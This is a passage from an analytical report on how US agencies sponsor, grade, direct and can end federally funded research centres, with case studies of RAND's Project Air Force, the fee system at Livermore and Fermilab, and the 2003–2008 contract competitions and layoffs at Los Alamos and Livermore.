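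The quality of these reviews has varied widely. GAO found in 2008 that Defense Department offices began their analyses one to two years before an agreement expired. For MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, the department convened a panel that included a former Air Force official, retired senior officers and an industry representative. The panel concluded that no other organization could run a comparable research program. At Health and Human Services, senior managers discussed whether to keep the department's cancer research center but followed no formal procedure. According to Gallo, NASA's inspector general found in 2009 that the agency had not done the assessment of possible competitors to run the Jet Propulsion Laboratory that the regulation required.

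Unlike a conversation among managers, a thorough review gives a center some protection, because it leaves a recent record of praise that an appointee who wants to close the center would have to explain away.

### Ending a center halfway through its agreement

Suppose the Air Force renews its agreement for RAND's Project Air Force for five years in October 2026, and the president who takes office in January 2029 wants to end the center that spring. The dates are invented, but the regulation and past practice suggest roughly these steps.

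1. Air Force officials stop ordering new work. In 2008 most centers had no appropriation of their own and lived on projects that government offices bought from them, so this can begin without a formal decision to close anything. RAND has no right to orders that the Air Force has not placed. Congress is the larger obstacle. For fiscal 2008 its negotiators directed $31 million to Project Air Force, about three quarters of the center's annual funding, in the report that accompanied the defense spending bill. Agencies usually follow directions of this kind, though a report does not have the force of law.
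2. The Air Force reviews its need for the center. The regulation requires a review before an agreement is extended and does not clearly require one before an early end. But it also makes the agency head's decision to continue or end sponsorship depend on a review, so a careful lawyer would want one on file.
3. The Air Force tells other agencies that use the center and gives them a chance to take over as sponsor. Any agency that accepts could keep the center alive, but its head would probably answer to the same president.
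4. The secretary of the Air Force decides. Under the practice that GAO described, the Pentagon's under secretary for acquisition also had to agree. Neither Congress nor RAND has a vote under section 35.017.
5. If no other agency takes over, the Air Force has to phase the center out. SamSearch, a commercial service for government contractors, reproduces the codified termination clause, which sets no minimum period for this. The sponsoring agreement or the sponsor's policies determine who gets the assets and who pays the debts. RAND can keep the researchers if it finds other work for them.
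6. A contracting officer ends the contract. Federal contracts that reimburse a contractor's costs normally include a clause that lets the government terminate them for its own convenience, even if the contractor has done nothing wrong.

RAND could mainly contest how much the government owed it. It could claim its costs for completed work and for winding down, and take a dispute over the amount to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims. It could also challenge the termination itself, but these tribunals rarely overturn a termination for convenience without proof of bad faith or a clear abuse of discretion.

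RAND might have a better argument if the Air Force had skipped the review or failed to offer the center to other agencies. But a court might not enforce these duties at an operator's request, since section 35.017 provides no hearing or appeal. The Air Force could avoid most of the risk by ordering little new work and letting the agreement expire in 2031.

Closing a center takes less public process than creating one or changing its mission, because only creation and mission changes require public notice and a message to the White House science office. An administration that dislikes a center's work may find it easier to close the center than to redirect it openly. At Sandia the obstacle to closure would be practical, since the government would still need somebody to do the weapons work.

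### The 2025 rewriting

In April 2025 President Trump ordered an overhaul of the Federal Acquisition Regulation to reduce it to the rules required by statute or needed for sound purchasing. The rewritten Part 35 moves the rules for research centers from section 35.017 to a new subpart, 35.4. A line-by-line comparison dated July 25, 2025, of the two versions of the regulation shows mostly shorter sentences and plainer verbs.

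| Subject | Codified section 35.017 | Rewritten subpart 35.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Objectivity and independence, in the public interest | Same duty |
| Using special access to compete with firms | Not the government's intent | Centers must not do it |
| Notice before creating a center or changing its mission | Refers to notice rules in another part | At least one notice, 90 days or more before the contract action, with a request for comments |
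| Length of agreement | Up to five years, renewable | Same |
| Review before renewal | May take place alongside the budget process | No mention of the budget process |
| Who decides on renewal | Head of the sponsoring agency | Same |
| End of sponsorship | Transfer to another agency, or phase-out | Same |

The only clearly stricter duty applies to the centers and concerns their use of special access. The rewrite does not change the sponsor's power, and an administration would follow nearly the same steps to end Project Air Force under either version.

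The version that applies in December 2026 depends on the agency. Agencies first adopt the overhaul through deviations, which authorize their contracting officers to follow the new text instead of the codified regulation until a formal rulemaking changes that regulation. A sponsor applies subpart 35.4 if it has a deviation in force and section 35.017 otherwise. Existing agreements keep their terms until someone amends or renews them.

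The codified text remained in place well after the overhaul began. SamSearch shows the termination clause in a version dated April 16, 2026, and Gallo's May 2026 report cites section 35.017 throughout its description of the rules. It is unclear whether every sponsor had adopted the new text by December, or whether a final rule had replaced the old one.

### Congress's limits on the Defense Department

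An administration cannot rewrite a statute in the same way. One permanent law, which both versions of the regulation repeat, restricts how the heads of the Defense Department, the military services, Homeland Security and NASA spend Defense Department money. They may not use it to operate a research center that did not exist before June 2, 1986, until they have reported the center's purpose and mission to Congress and waited 60 days.

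Congress has added a stricter limit in the yearly defense spending acts, which since 1993 have barred the Defense Department from establishing new centers, Gallo reports. The department sponsored eleven centers in 1995 and ten in early 2026.

Lawmakers adopted these limits to control the centers' growth and to answer complaints from private firms, but the ban also gives existing centers some protection. An administration that closed Project Air Force could not replace it with a new center of the same status unless Congress made an exception. It could still give the work to another existing center, or keep Project Air Force and replace RAND as its operator, so the ban protects the center more than the organization that runs it.

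Congress also caps how much work the Defense Department can buy from its centers. The cap is measured in staff-years of technical effort, each roughly a year's work by one member of the technical staff. Congress sets the total each year, with a separate limit for some intelligence programs, and the Pentagon divides it among the centers. Work for customers outside the department does not count toward the cap.

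The cap dates from the early 1990s, when critics in Congress thought the Pentagon was using its centers inefficiently. By 2008 the overall defense budget had grown by about 40%, but the cap had stayed roughly level, so the department turned away or postponed some suitable projects. Ten years later, officials told GAO that demand for the centers' work was still well above the limit and that they were deferring some of it to later years.

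The Defense Science Board's task force had objected to the cap in 1995. It thought an artificial limit on Pentagon work was pushing the centers' parent organizations to look for business elsewhere, which distracted them from the centers. The task force also opposed special limits on salaries at the centers and warned that these would lower the quality of the staff.

The cap has mixed effects on the centers' political insulation. It makes Pentagon offices wait for the centers' time, so a center that angers one office may find another ready to use its analysts. But it also lets the officials who divide the total quietly punish a center by moving its staff-years to a rival, without cutting the defense budget or announcing a closure. In 2016 the Defense Business Board wrote that it was unclear how rigorously officials divided the total.

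### What GAO found about oversight

Because the rules leave so much to the sponsor, they depend on how well the sponsor supervises its centers. GAO has found gaps in that supervision for years. In 2008 it reported that the Departments of Homeland Security and Health and Human Services had no specific requirements for handling conflicts of interest of individual employees at their centers. It recommended that both revise their policies, and that sponsors set up a regular forum to compare practices. Each department had been working out its own methods, although Homeland Security had copied much of the Pentagon's management plan.

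GAO found in a 2013 report that the Energy Department was not consistently following its own procedures for approving outside work, recovering its costs and reviewing the program. In December 2019, GAO found that all five of the Pentagon's study and analysis centers had conflict-of-interest policies in line with the rules.

GAO found in 2022 that the Pentagon's office of the under secretary for research and engineering did not receive annual performance data on the centers, according to Legis1, a political news service that summarized Gallo's 2026 report. Without the data, the office could not easily spot duplicate work or tell whether the centers still served the Pentagon's priorities. A 2024 review found that Homeland Security's process for coordinating research might miss some projects at its centers.

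These reviews covered waste, duplication and private conflicts of interest. They contain little about whether sponsors pressed centers to change their findings, and a sponsor could follow all of GAO's recommendations and still apply that pressure. Collecting performance data every year would help a competent official defend a good center against a hostile appointee, but it would also give the appointee more material to search for a reason to close the center.

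## Fees, grades and the Energy Department's direction of its laboratories, 1990–2026

Federal rules require a review every five years, but the Department of Energy also grades its laboratories every year and ties part of the operator's pay to the grade. In fiscal 2025 the company that runs Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory could earn up to $51.1 million, depending on how NNSA officials rated its work.

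### Why the department began to grade its contractors

Until about 1990, the Energy Department repaid its operators for nearly everything they spent and supervised them lightly. Some companies that ran weapons plants could already earn performance fees, but the university contracts had few measurable targets.

Pollution and safety scandals ended this arrangement. In June 1989 federal agents raided Rocky Flats, a plutonium plant near Denver that Rockwell International ran for the department, and Rockwell later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. James Watkins, the energy secretary under the first President Bush, sent teams of inspectors to plants and laboratories across the country. In 1990 GAO put the department's contract management on its first list of high-risk government programs.

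In 1992 the department wrote performance measures into the University of California's contracts for the Los Alamos, Livermore and Berkeley laboratories. Two years later a reform team under President Clinton's energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, recommended more competition for contracts and fees that depended on results. In principle, the department would now specify the results it wanted and let the operator decide how to achieve them.

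The department also kept close control of the laboratories' methods. According to the National Academies' *Governance and Management of the Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2020), the inspections of the early 1990s shifted the weapons laboratories' attention from their mission to following rules, and morale fell. The Cold War had just ended, and many people were already questioning the laboratories' purpose.

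### How a laboratory gets its grade

Each year's cycle starts with a performance evaluation and measurement plan, in which the department sets a laboratory's goals, their weights and how it will grade them. NNSA and the operator of Los Alamos signed the laboratory's fiscal 2025 plan in September 2024, shortly before the fiscal year began (NNSA 2024). These plans list objectives under each goal, most of them broadly worded, and sometimes a specific result with a deadline. Livermore, for example, had to move its new supercomputer, El Capitan, onto the classified network by September 30, 2025.

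During the year, officials collect evidence from inspections, audits and the operator's own checks, and give the operator feedback twice. After September 30, the operator submits a self-assessment and can ask to meet the fee determining official, the NNSA officer who considers the self-assessment but sets the fee alone. A rating of "Excellent" earns the operator 91% to 100% of the available fee, "Very Good" 76% to 90%, and "Good" 51% to 75%.

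The Energy Department's Office of Science, which sponsors most of the civilian laboratories, gives them letter grades. The department's *Amendment of Solicitation/Modification of Contract* (2025) contains the fiscal 2026 plan for grading Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago. Three goals cover science and four cover operations such as safety and security. An eighth goal, leadership, makes up a quarter of each of the final science and operations scores.

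The science score sets the percentage of the fee, and the operations score can then reduce it. If Fermilab's operator scored 3.4 out of 4.3 for science, it would qualify for 91% of its fee. An operations score of 3.0 would multiply that by 95%, leaving about 86%.

Program offices in Washington grade the science, and each office's grade is weighted by its spending at the laboratory. Under the plan, they must consider peer review, citations and major prizes as well as the department's needs. An official who wanted to mark down good physics for political reasons would therefore have to ignore some of the plan's criteria. The operations criteria leave more room for politically motivated grading, because an operator can earn a B+ only if nothing it did could harm the department's reputation.

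### What one goal was worth at Livermore

NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) for Livermore, dated December 12, gives the operator 91% of its fee, the lowest percentage rated "Excellent." The report lists the money available and the percentage earned for each goal, and the last two columns are calculated by multiplying these figures.

| Goal, fiscal 2025 | Available | Share earned | Earned | Lost |
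|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | $20.43 million | 93% | $19.00 million | $1.43 million |
| Global nuclear security | $5.11 million | 95% | $4.85 million | $0.26 million |
| Science and technology | $5.11 million | 98% | $5.01 million | $0.10 million |
| Operations ("mission enablement") | $7.66 million | 76% | $5.82 million | $1.84 million |
| Construction and infrastructure | $5.11 million | 90% | $4.60 million | $0.51 million |
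| Leadership | $7.66 million | 95% | $7.28 million | $0.38 million |
| Total | $51.08 million | 91% | $46.56 million | $4.52 million |

The operator lost the most on operations, where the complaints concerned routine management rather than scientific findings. Managers had been slow to escalate security incidents and had left security problems from 2023 unresolved. More than 200 radiation badges that staff should have returned since 2019 were missing. The operator had also asked to offer extra pay and benefits without submitting a full cost analysis.

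These sums are small beside the laboratory's budget. *Federal Security Laboratory Governance Panels* (Howieson, Clavin and Sedenberg 2013) put Livermore's budget at about $1.6 billion in fiscal 2012, and it has grown since. The $1.84 million lost on operations is about a tenth of 1% of even that older figure, and the whole fee for the weapons goal is about 1.3%. The fee also goes to the operator's owners, and the government repays the laboratory's costs separately, so a bad grade does not directly take money from research.

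### Why the grade matters more than the fee

A grade can also decide how long an operator keeps its contract. Fermilab's present operator, Fermi Forward Discovery Group, took over in January 2025 on a contract that runs to the end of 2029 and can be extended by up to 15 years if its grades are good.

To earn the first three of those years, the operator needs at least a B+ in both science and operations for its first nine months, then at least an A- in science and a B+ in operations in each of the next two fiscal years. If it misses this first extension, it can't earn any of the later ones. A fiscal 2026 science score of 3.4, a B+, instead of 3.5, an A-, would cost the operator three percentage points of the fee and end its chance of earning any of the 15 extra years. The department could still extend the contract another way, as NNSA did at Livermore in 2025 without a competition, but the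 operator would depend on the department's goodwill.

An operator keeps the contract years it has earned with good grades only if the government still needs the work and has money for it, and if the operator agrees to contract changes that bring in new department policies. A university that refused to sign a new policy clause might therefore lose years it had already earned, so this last condition gives the government more political leverage than the fee does.

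Grades also affect an operator's reputation. Agencies look at past performance when they choose contractors, and rivals can now read the weapons laboratories' results. Tri-Valley CAREs, a local critic of Livermore, writes in *Livermore Lab Performance Critiqued, Warhead Delays Noted, Plutonium Pit Work Touted* that it and two allies filed information requests for nearly a decade before NNSA began to post the performance reports. The trade press now covers the reports each year. Exchange Monitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025* reported that Los Alamos had received only a "Very Good."

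### What changed between Biden's plans and Trump's

A new administration could try to redirect a laboratory by changing the weights used in its grades. Livermore's weights changed before the election.

| Livermore's goals | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Global nuclear security | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Science and technology | 15% | 10% | 10% |
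| Operations | 20% | 15% | 15% |
| Construction and infrastructure | (within operations) | 10% | 10% |
| Leadership | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Fee at stake | $48.0 million | $51.1 million | $59.8 million |

NNSA set five goals for Livermore in fiscal 2024. For fiscal 2025 it made construction a separate goal, taking part of the new goal's weight from science. The Los Alamos plan from September 2024 also had a separate construction goal, worth 15%. This was an ordinary program change under Biden, when the weapons laboratories had many new buildings to put up. Trump's officials kept all of Livermore's weights for fiscal 2026.

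Political priorities appear in the wording of the plans. Under Livermore's original plan for fiscal 2025, the operator was to advance the government's "climate resiliency and sustainability goals," support carbon-free electricity and help with "diversity program efforts," all priorities of Biden's. The version that NNSA attached to its report that December dropped all three and called for more on-site power generation "where applicable." Officials had changed the text during the year for which they were grading the operator. Under the plan, they should prefer to agree on changes with the operator, but the government keeps the right to act alone.

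The grades also reflected the new priorities. Under a leadership objective about attracting and keeping skilled staff, NNSA credited senior managers with acting promptly on executive orders about diversity programs and "gender ideology," and with removing references to climate change from the laboratory's public material. The plan does not weight this objective separately. If the six leadership objectives counted equally, each would be worth about $1.3 million.

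Livermore's managers had reasons to comply other than the $1.3 million, including the orders themselves and the contract extension, so the money was not necessarily their motive. But the report shows that political compliance can become part of a graded record within a year of an election, and that the department can reward it without creating a new goal.

Some edits for fiscal 2026 are harder to classify. NNSA asked Livermore to explore and expand uses of artificial intelligence, which Trump has promoted, but the laboratory already had several AI projects under Biden. A change to the guidance on discretionary research is less visible but may matter more. Under the earlier plans, the operator had to match this research to both the laboratory's own strategy and NNSA's priorities, while the new plan mentions only the department's priorities.

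That discretionary money pays for projects the laboratory chooses itself, up to a limit set by Congress. The National Academies put it at 5% to 6% of each weapons laboratory's budget and noted that it supported 24% of Sandia's materials science, one of the laboratory's main research areas. The new wording may only be an editorial change, since NNSA also merged six science objectives into three. If graders take it literally, it narrows the part of the agenda that laboratories have controlled most.

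Fermilab's plan shows fewer signs of politics. Its structure of eight goals, three for science and five for management and operations, has lasted through four changes of president. The DOE Office of Science's *Office of Science Laboratory Performance Appraisal Process*, an archived page from 2008, describes the same structure and the same scoring system at all ten of the office's laboratories.

The clearest change at Fermilab under Trump helped the operator. In October 2025 the department removed a rule that extensions after the first also required a minimum grade in every goal. Revisions are common. The Department of Energy's *Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan* (2025) for the operator's first nine months was already in its second revision in January 2025, and a third followed. A changed plan is therefore weak evidence of political interference unless the new wording suggests it.

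### Directors, directives and stop-work orders

The department's contracts also give it powers that do not depend on grades. Each contract names the laboratory's director and a few other managers as key personnel, and the operator needs the contracting officer's consent to replace them. An administration can therefore veto a new director.

A standard clause in the department's contracts lets the contracting officer require the operator to take an employee off the work. It applies when the department considers the employee incompetent, careless, insubordinate or harmful to its mission and the operator has not removed them. It also covers the laboratory's most senior manager in cases of serious performance failures. The clause weakens the claim that officials can't act against an individual scientist through a contract. Employees' main protection is that the energy secretary must personally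 approve the demand, which makes a quiet removal difficult. An official who wanted a quiet removal would do better to persuade the operator informally.

The operator must also follow the department directives listed in its contract, which are standing orders on subjects such as security, safety, travel and project management. The contracting officer can add to the list without the operator's agreement, after giving the operator a chance to explain what the change would cost. A new administration can therefore rewrite a directive and apply it to every laboratory without renegotiating the contracts.

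Fermilab's contract also lets the contracting officer issue a written order at any time to stop all or any part of the work for 90 days. The officer must then cancel the order or terminate the work it covers, unless the two sides agree to a longer pause. The operator can claim its extra costs but has no right to continue the work. An official could use this power to halt one project and leave the rest of the laboratory alone, which is harder to do with a budget cut or a low grade.

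### Complaints about too much direction

Outside reviewers have objected to this degree of control for three decades. In February 1995 a task force under Robert Galvin, a former head of Motorola, reported to the energy secretary's advisory board that the department micromanaged its laboratories. The task force argued that the government had come close to running the laboratories itself, although contractors were nominally in charge. It proposed moving them to a nonprofit corporation, whose trustees would have stood between the scientists and the energy secretary. Neither the department nor Congress adopted the idea.

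In 2014, a panel led by Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral, delivered another review of the weapons laboratories that Congress had requested. The panel called the relationship between NNSA and its contractors "dysfunctional" and found that officials had seriously damaged the special relationship the laboratories should have as FFRDCs. Its list of what makes such centers valuable includes independence from "commercial, shareholder, political, or other associations," which is broader wording than the purchasing rules use.

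In 2015 a commission on all the department's laboratories suggested that they follow ordinary federal, state and national safety standards, instead of the department's own, for work that was neither nuclear nor especially dangerous. An NNSA plant in Kansas City had done this for years, apparently with success. In 2020 NNSA had still not extended the practice to its other sites.

By 2020 the National Academies found relations much better, at least among senior managers, but the burden on scientists had changed less. NNSA and its contractors had identified 91 burdensome rules, 72% of which came from the department or NNSA, and NNSA had promised to review 16 of them in 2019. Some senior scientists estimated that they spent up to a fifth of their time on administrative tasks that support staff could have done. The department had also drafted a model contract that gave laboratories more responsibility,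 and signed one with SLAC, an accelerator laboratory in California. The reviewers heard that the department's staff then resisted using the model elsewhere.

The case for accountability is still strong. Operators spend public money and recover almost all their costs, so they risk little of their own money if a project fails. Rocky Flats showed what can happen when nobody checks their work. In fiscal 2025, according to Exchange Monitor, NNSA wrote that the contractor at Savannah River, in South Carolina, had "underperformed" in building a plutonium plant. Taxpayers would pay for a failure there whether or not officials noticed it.

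The National Academies suspected that the operators' own managers, rather than the department, had imposed many of the rules that irritated scientists, sometimes because the managers thought NNSA wanted those rules. Howieson and colleagues gathered the views of laboratory directors and officials for the White House science office, and heard of good and bad laboratories under every form of management. Their panels wanted less oversight everywhere but did not think that moving laboratories from federal to contractor management would reduce it.

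These reviews mainly described inefficiency, such as delayed decisions, travel approvals and requests for data. They did not accuse officials of suppressing findings, but officials can use the same channels to give political instructions. An operator that already asks headquarters for permission to do routine things would probably struggle to refuse an unusual order, and its managers may guess what officials want before anyone tells them.

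The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is moving toward more measurement. In October 2026 it announced a framework for judging its in-house laboratories, FFRDCs and university research centers, in a statement reprinted by the St. Kitts Nevis Observer. Officials will write separate measures for each type of organization, with results that auditors can check, and will start with a limited pilot.

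According to the announcement, which does not mention fees or contract extensions, the measures should help leaders decide how to divide resources. A low score could therefore eventually reduce a center's funding. Measures that outsiders can verify might also protect a productive center from an official who dislikes it. Which effect is stronger will depend on who writes the measures and how often the measures change.

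### A protected channel for advice on nuclear weapons

Congress has limited the department's control over what a laboratory director can say on one subject, the nuclear stockpile. When the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, presidents lost the most direct evidence that the weapons would work. President Clinton began a yearly assessment of the stockpile in 1995, and Congress put it into law in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2003.

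Each year the directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia must report their own judgment of the safety, reliability and performance of the weapons their laboratories are responsible for. They must also say whether the country needs an underground nuclear test to resolve a problem. The reports go to the secretaries of energy and defense, who can add comments but must send the reports to the president unchanged. The president forwards them to Congress. A separate law forbids anyone, including the president's representatives, from punishing or restraining a director for giving professional views on the stockpile to the president or Congress.

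The energy secretary supported the laboratory directors who opposed Carter's test ban in 1978. A director who disagreed with the secretary today would have a legal duty to report and a guaranteed route to Congress, which is far more than the purchasing rules offer.

The protection is limited because the department still has to approve each new director and still grades the operator's leadership, and a director who expected trouble could soften a judgment before writing it down. The law also covers only nuclear weapons, and no comparable statute requires officials to send Congress the unchanged findings of a climate scientist at the same laboratory.

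## Competing the Los Alamos and Livermore contracts, and what followed, 2003–2026

The University of California ran Los Alamos from 1943 and Livermore from 1952. Until 2003 it never had to bid for either contract, and few people at either laboratory had reason to think that the government would replace their employer. In April 2003 George W. Bush's energy secretary, Spencer Abraham, announced that other organizations could compete for Los Alamos when the university's contract expired in September 2005. Competition for the Livermore contract followed soon afterwards.

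### Scandals at Los Alamos

In December 1999 prosecutors charged Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos physicist, with 59 counts of mishandling nuclear secrets, but they later dropped all but one. In 2000 two computer hard drives with classified data went missing at the laboratory. President Clinton's energy secretary, Bill Richardson, demanded reforms but kept the University of California as the contractor. Two days before George W. Bush took office in January 2001, Richardson ordered a new extension without competition, although the existing contract had nearly two years to run. Billy Tauzin, the Republican chairman of the committee that oversaw the department, complained about the extension at a hearing in May 2003, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Review of the University of California's Management Contract for Los Alamos* (2003).

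The extension helped keep the university in place throughout Bush's first term. Abraham let the contract run because his deputies advised him that ending it early would disrupt the laboratory's work and hurt morale. Outgoing officials can therefore use a long contract to protect an operator from their successors for several years, if the successors think ending it early would do more harm than good.

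The next scandal concerned money. The laboratory had hired two former police officers, Glenn Walp and Steven Doran, to improve its investigations of theft and other crimes, but fired them in late 2002 after they uncovered management problems. Government Executive's *Energy separates contracts for Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore* (2004) lists this episode among the reasons for Abraham's decision. The department's inspector general questioned more than $14 million of the laboratory's costs. One employee had bought 13 pairs of supposedly work-related shoes in 18 months, 12 of them running or sports shoes. By spring 2003 the director and more than a dozen others had lost their positions.

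Linton Brooks, the acting head of NNSA, told the committee that the university had supervised science and security but neglected business systems. He also blamed his own agency, whose officials had checked separate items in the contract without assessing how well the laboratory worked as a whole. His most basic complaint was that the culture at Los Alamos "exalted science and devalued business practices." He and the deputy energy secretary still praised the research.

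Members of both parties had wanted a competition, and their complaints concerned property, security and the treatment of whistleblowers. None of this suggests that a new administration was punishing scientists for their findings. But some of the people who suffered for the failures had not caused them. Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who had studied weapons scientists since the 1980s, argued in *The assault on Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2011) that politicians and administrators had damaged the laboratory in the name of security and efficiency. He said morale was the worst in its history, according to a summary of his article *Structure, not scientists to blame for Los Alamos failings* (2011). Gusterson had known the staff long enough to be a good witness on morale, but that doesn't settle whether the laboratory needed better accounting.

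### Congress names five laboratories

Until the mid-1990s, the Energy Department normally extended its laboratory contracts without seeking other bids. In *Contract Reform*, Nazzaro (2003) testified to Congress for GAO that ten of the department's sixteen contracts for research centers had never been open to competition. The department had usually sought bids when a for-profit company ran the laboratory, when the laboratory's mission changed, or when the operator performed poorly. From fiscal 1998, Congress's annual spending laws required competition unless the energy secretary granted and justified a waiver.

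In December 2003, Congress went further and barred the department from paying for any laboratory contract awarded without competition more than 50 years earlier, unless the secretary promised within 60 days to seek bids or let the contract lapse. The law named five laboratories: Ames, Argonne, Berkeley, Livermore and Los Alamos. In January 2004, Abraham agreed to compete the four contracts he had not already opened to bids, according to the Department of Energy's *Implementation of Fiscal Year (FY) 2004 Legislative Provisions* (2004).

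Livermore therefore faced a competition mainly because its contract was old. GAO had found security and project management problems there too, but the law would have applied even without them. Congress could force the competition because it controls the department's money and the university had no legal claim to a renewal.

In a memorandum reproduced in the Department of Energy's *DOE To Compete Los Alamos National Laboratory Management and Operations Contract* (2003), Abraham ordered that any competition keep the existing workforce, protect current employees' pensions, and preserve the laboratory's "culture of scientific skepticism and peer review." He also accepted advice not to split the laboratory between one contractor for science and another for business. In June 2004 the Department of Energy (2004) announced separate competitions for the two weapons laboratories, to attract as many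 bidders as possible.

### The bids and the new companies

In a 2004 poll of 3,271 of the university's faculty members, about two thirds wanted the university to bid and 21% did not. Some opponents said that bad publicity from the laboratories was damaging the university's name. A university that cares about its reputation might defend its scientists against officials, but it might also give up the laboratory.

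The first rival was the University of Texas, whose governing board in February 2004 approved spending up to $500,000 to explore a bid, the Los Angeles Times' *UC Gets Rival for Federal Contract* reported. Texas eventually joined Lockheed Martin, which already ran Sandia. The University of California joined the engineering company Bechtel, and their team won Los Alamos in December 2005. The Associated Press' *University wins contract to run Los Alamos lab* put the contract at $512 million over seven years. That is about $73 million a year, far too little to run the laboratory, so the figure must refer to the operator's fee.

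The winners formed a company, Los Alamos National Security (LANS), which took over in June 2006. Its other members were the engineering firms Babcock & Wilcox and URS. The same partners, with the research organization Battelle, formed Lawrence Livermore National Security (LLNS), which took over Livermore in October 2007. According to the American Physical Society article *It's a Bumpy Ride to Private Management for Los Alamos, Livermore*, only private companies could bid, so the university had to compete through joint ventures.

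Most scientists kept the same jobs under a new employer. Existing staff could choose between a pension modeled on the university's and a retirement savings plan, while new hires got only the savings plan. Each laboratory's director also became president of the company that ran it. The university kept a share in both companies, but its new partners expected a profit, and much more money now depended on the government's yearly grades.

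### What the handovers cost

The yearly management fee rose from $8 million to $46 million, according to *Layoffs likely at Livermore lab* (2008), a newspaper story reposted on a blog for the laboratory's employees. The company also lacked the university's tax exemption and had to pay more for medical benefits and pensions. *Living in fantasy world* (2008), an unsigned account from the laboratory's point of view, put the added taxes and benefits at $85 million a year and the added fees and management expenses at about $45 million.

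After guards and information security at Livermore did badly in a federal test in April 2008, NNSA cut the operator's fee for that year by about 30%, according to *Livermore Lab Has to Pay for Safety and Security Problems*, a post by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight.

Staff numbers fell quickly after the change of management. The UCSD Guardian, a student newspaper at the University of California, San Diego, reported a drop of 2,000. Los Alamos had a $170 million shortfall, and about 450 employees had applied to leave voluntarily by December 2007, according to Physics Today's *450 LANL employees apply to voluntarily leave* (2007).

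Senior managers are more likely than scientists to leave when a laboratory changes operators. The National Academies found that when Sandia changed operators in 2017, all the top managers and many middle managers left, but most of the staff stayed.

| Laboratory and item | Before | After | Price year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore, yearly fee | $8 million | $46 million | 2008 report | *Layoffs likely at Livermore lab* |
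| Livermore, fee after grading | Not comparable | $37.7 million paid of $53.7 million possible | Fiscal 2008 | POGO |
| Livermore, taxes and benefits | University tax-exempt | $85 million a year more | 2008 report | *Living in fantasy world* |
| Livermore, fees and expenses together | University's costs | About $45 million a year more | 2008 report | *Living in fantasy world* |
| Livermore, staff | About 8,800 | About 6,800 in 2008 | Not a price | The UCSD Guardian |
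| Los Alamos, budget shortfall | Not comparable | $170 million | 2007 report | Physics Today |
| Sandia, top managers in 2017 | In post | All left | Not a price | National Academies |

The dollar figures are not adjusted for inflation. The $45 million for fees and expenses probably includes most of the $38 million rise in the fee, so adding the two would count most of that rise twice.

Higher fees at Los Alamos and Livermore also affected what other operators asked for. Lockheed Martin spent years trying to raise its fee at Sandia closer to those levels, according to the trade newsletter Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor.

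### The 2008 layoffs at Livermore

Livermore first cut about 500 temporary and support workers in January 2008. In March, 215 permanent employees took a buyout, Circuits Assembly reported. The savings were too small, so the operator asked NNSA for permission to dismiss permanent staff. In April, NNSA approved up to 535 dismissals, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *LLNL receives approval on Workforce Restructuring Plan* (2008).

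In May the operator laid off 440 people. *Livermore Lab laying off 440* (Mason 2008) reported that 110 of them were scientists and engineers with more than a decade of experience, and that the laboratory planned to cut about 100 more temporary workers. NNSA had approved the number, but the operator decided who would go.

Some former employees sued, claiming that the company had broken promises about their job security. In 2013 a jury awarded damages for breach of contract to the first five whose claims came to trial. In 2015 the company settled with a group of 130 for $37.25 million (Tabirian, 2015, *LLNL Pays $37.3M to Settle Lawsuit from Laid-Off Workers*), or about $287,000 each before legal costs. Contract law got these employees compensation, but only seven years after they were laid off, and it did not get their jobs back.

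### How much of this did the new operator cause?

In Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Miller announces next step workforce restructuring*, the laboratory's director, George Miller, blamed a total shortfall of $280 million on the cost of the management contract, higher operating costs, and a federal budget that was $100 million lower in fiscal 2008.

The breakdown in *Living in fantasy world* adds up to the same figure:

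- $100 million from the federal cut
- $50 million from inflation
- $85 million from taxes and benefits
- $45 million from management fees and expenses

The last two items came from the change of operator and make up $130 million, or 46% of the gap. According to Lobsenz in Defense Daily, Miller told a Senate subcommittee that the transition and inflation had together added $200 million in costs, close to the $180 million in the breakdown. Both accounts come from the laboratory's side, and its managers had an interest in describing the costs as beyond their control.

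The new company had expected about $80 million in extra costs. If that estimate covered only the handover, the handover cost about $50 million more than expected, and better planning might have prevented some of the layoffs.

The budget alone could lead to job cuts, as other laboratories show. Physics Today's *Experiments jobs cut at DOE labs* reports that SLAC, an accelerator laboratory that Stanford University had run throughout, cut 15% of its workforce that year, or about 225 jobs. It also reports that the department closed a neutron source at Argonne early, and 44 people there lost their jobs. Sandia, a weapons laboratory with no change of operator, planned to lose only dozens of workers.

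Los Alamos had a similar handover and a large shortfall, but it reduced its staff by about 550 through retirements and other voluntary departures, so a new operator did not make forced layoffs inevitable. At Livermore, the handover probably made a difficult year much worse, but it did not cause all the job losses. Physics Today counted the fall of nearly 2,000 over two years, while The UCSD Guardian dated all of it to the months since October 2007.

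The extra costs affected employees much like a budget cut that nobody had voted for. Members of Congress who wanted better security and bookkeeping had not asked for fewer scientists, and Abraham had ordered the department to keep the Los Alamos workforce. But a promise to keep employees at the handover does not protect them a year later if the new contract costs more and the budget does not grow.

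### Safety, security and science under the new companies

Los Alamos had serious safety problems before LANS took over from the university. In 2004, the laboratory closed for seven months after staff mishandled classified data and a laser partly blinded a student. The shutdown cost $370 million, according to Gallo.

In 2011, workers at Los Alamos placed several pieces of plutonium too close together and risked a nuclear chain reaction, even though industrial partners were supposed to bring better discipline. Many of the laboratory's nuclear safety engineers left after the incident, and a shutdown lasted four years, according to Scientific American's *Nuclear Weapons Site Alarms Shut Off, Scientists Inhale Uranium*, which drew on a Center for Public Integrity investigation.

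In February 2014, a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository in southern New Mexico, and released radiation. Workers had packed the drum with an organic cat litter that reacted with the nitrate salts in the waste. The repository stopped taking waste for almost three years.

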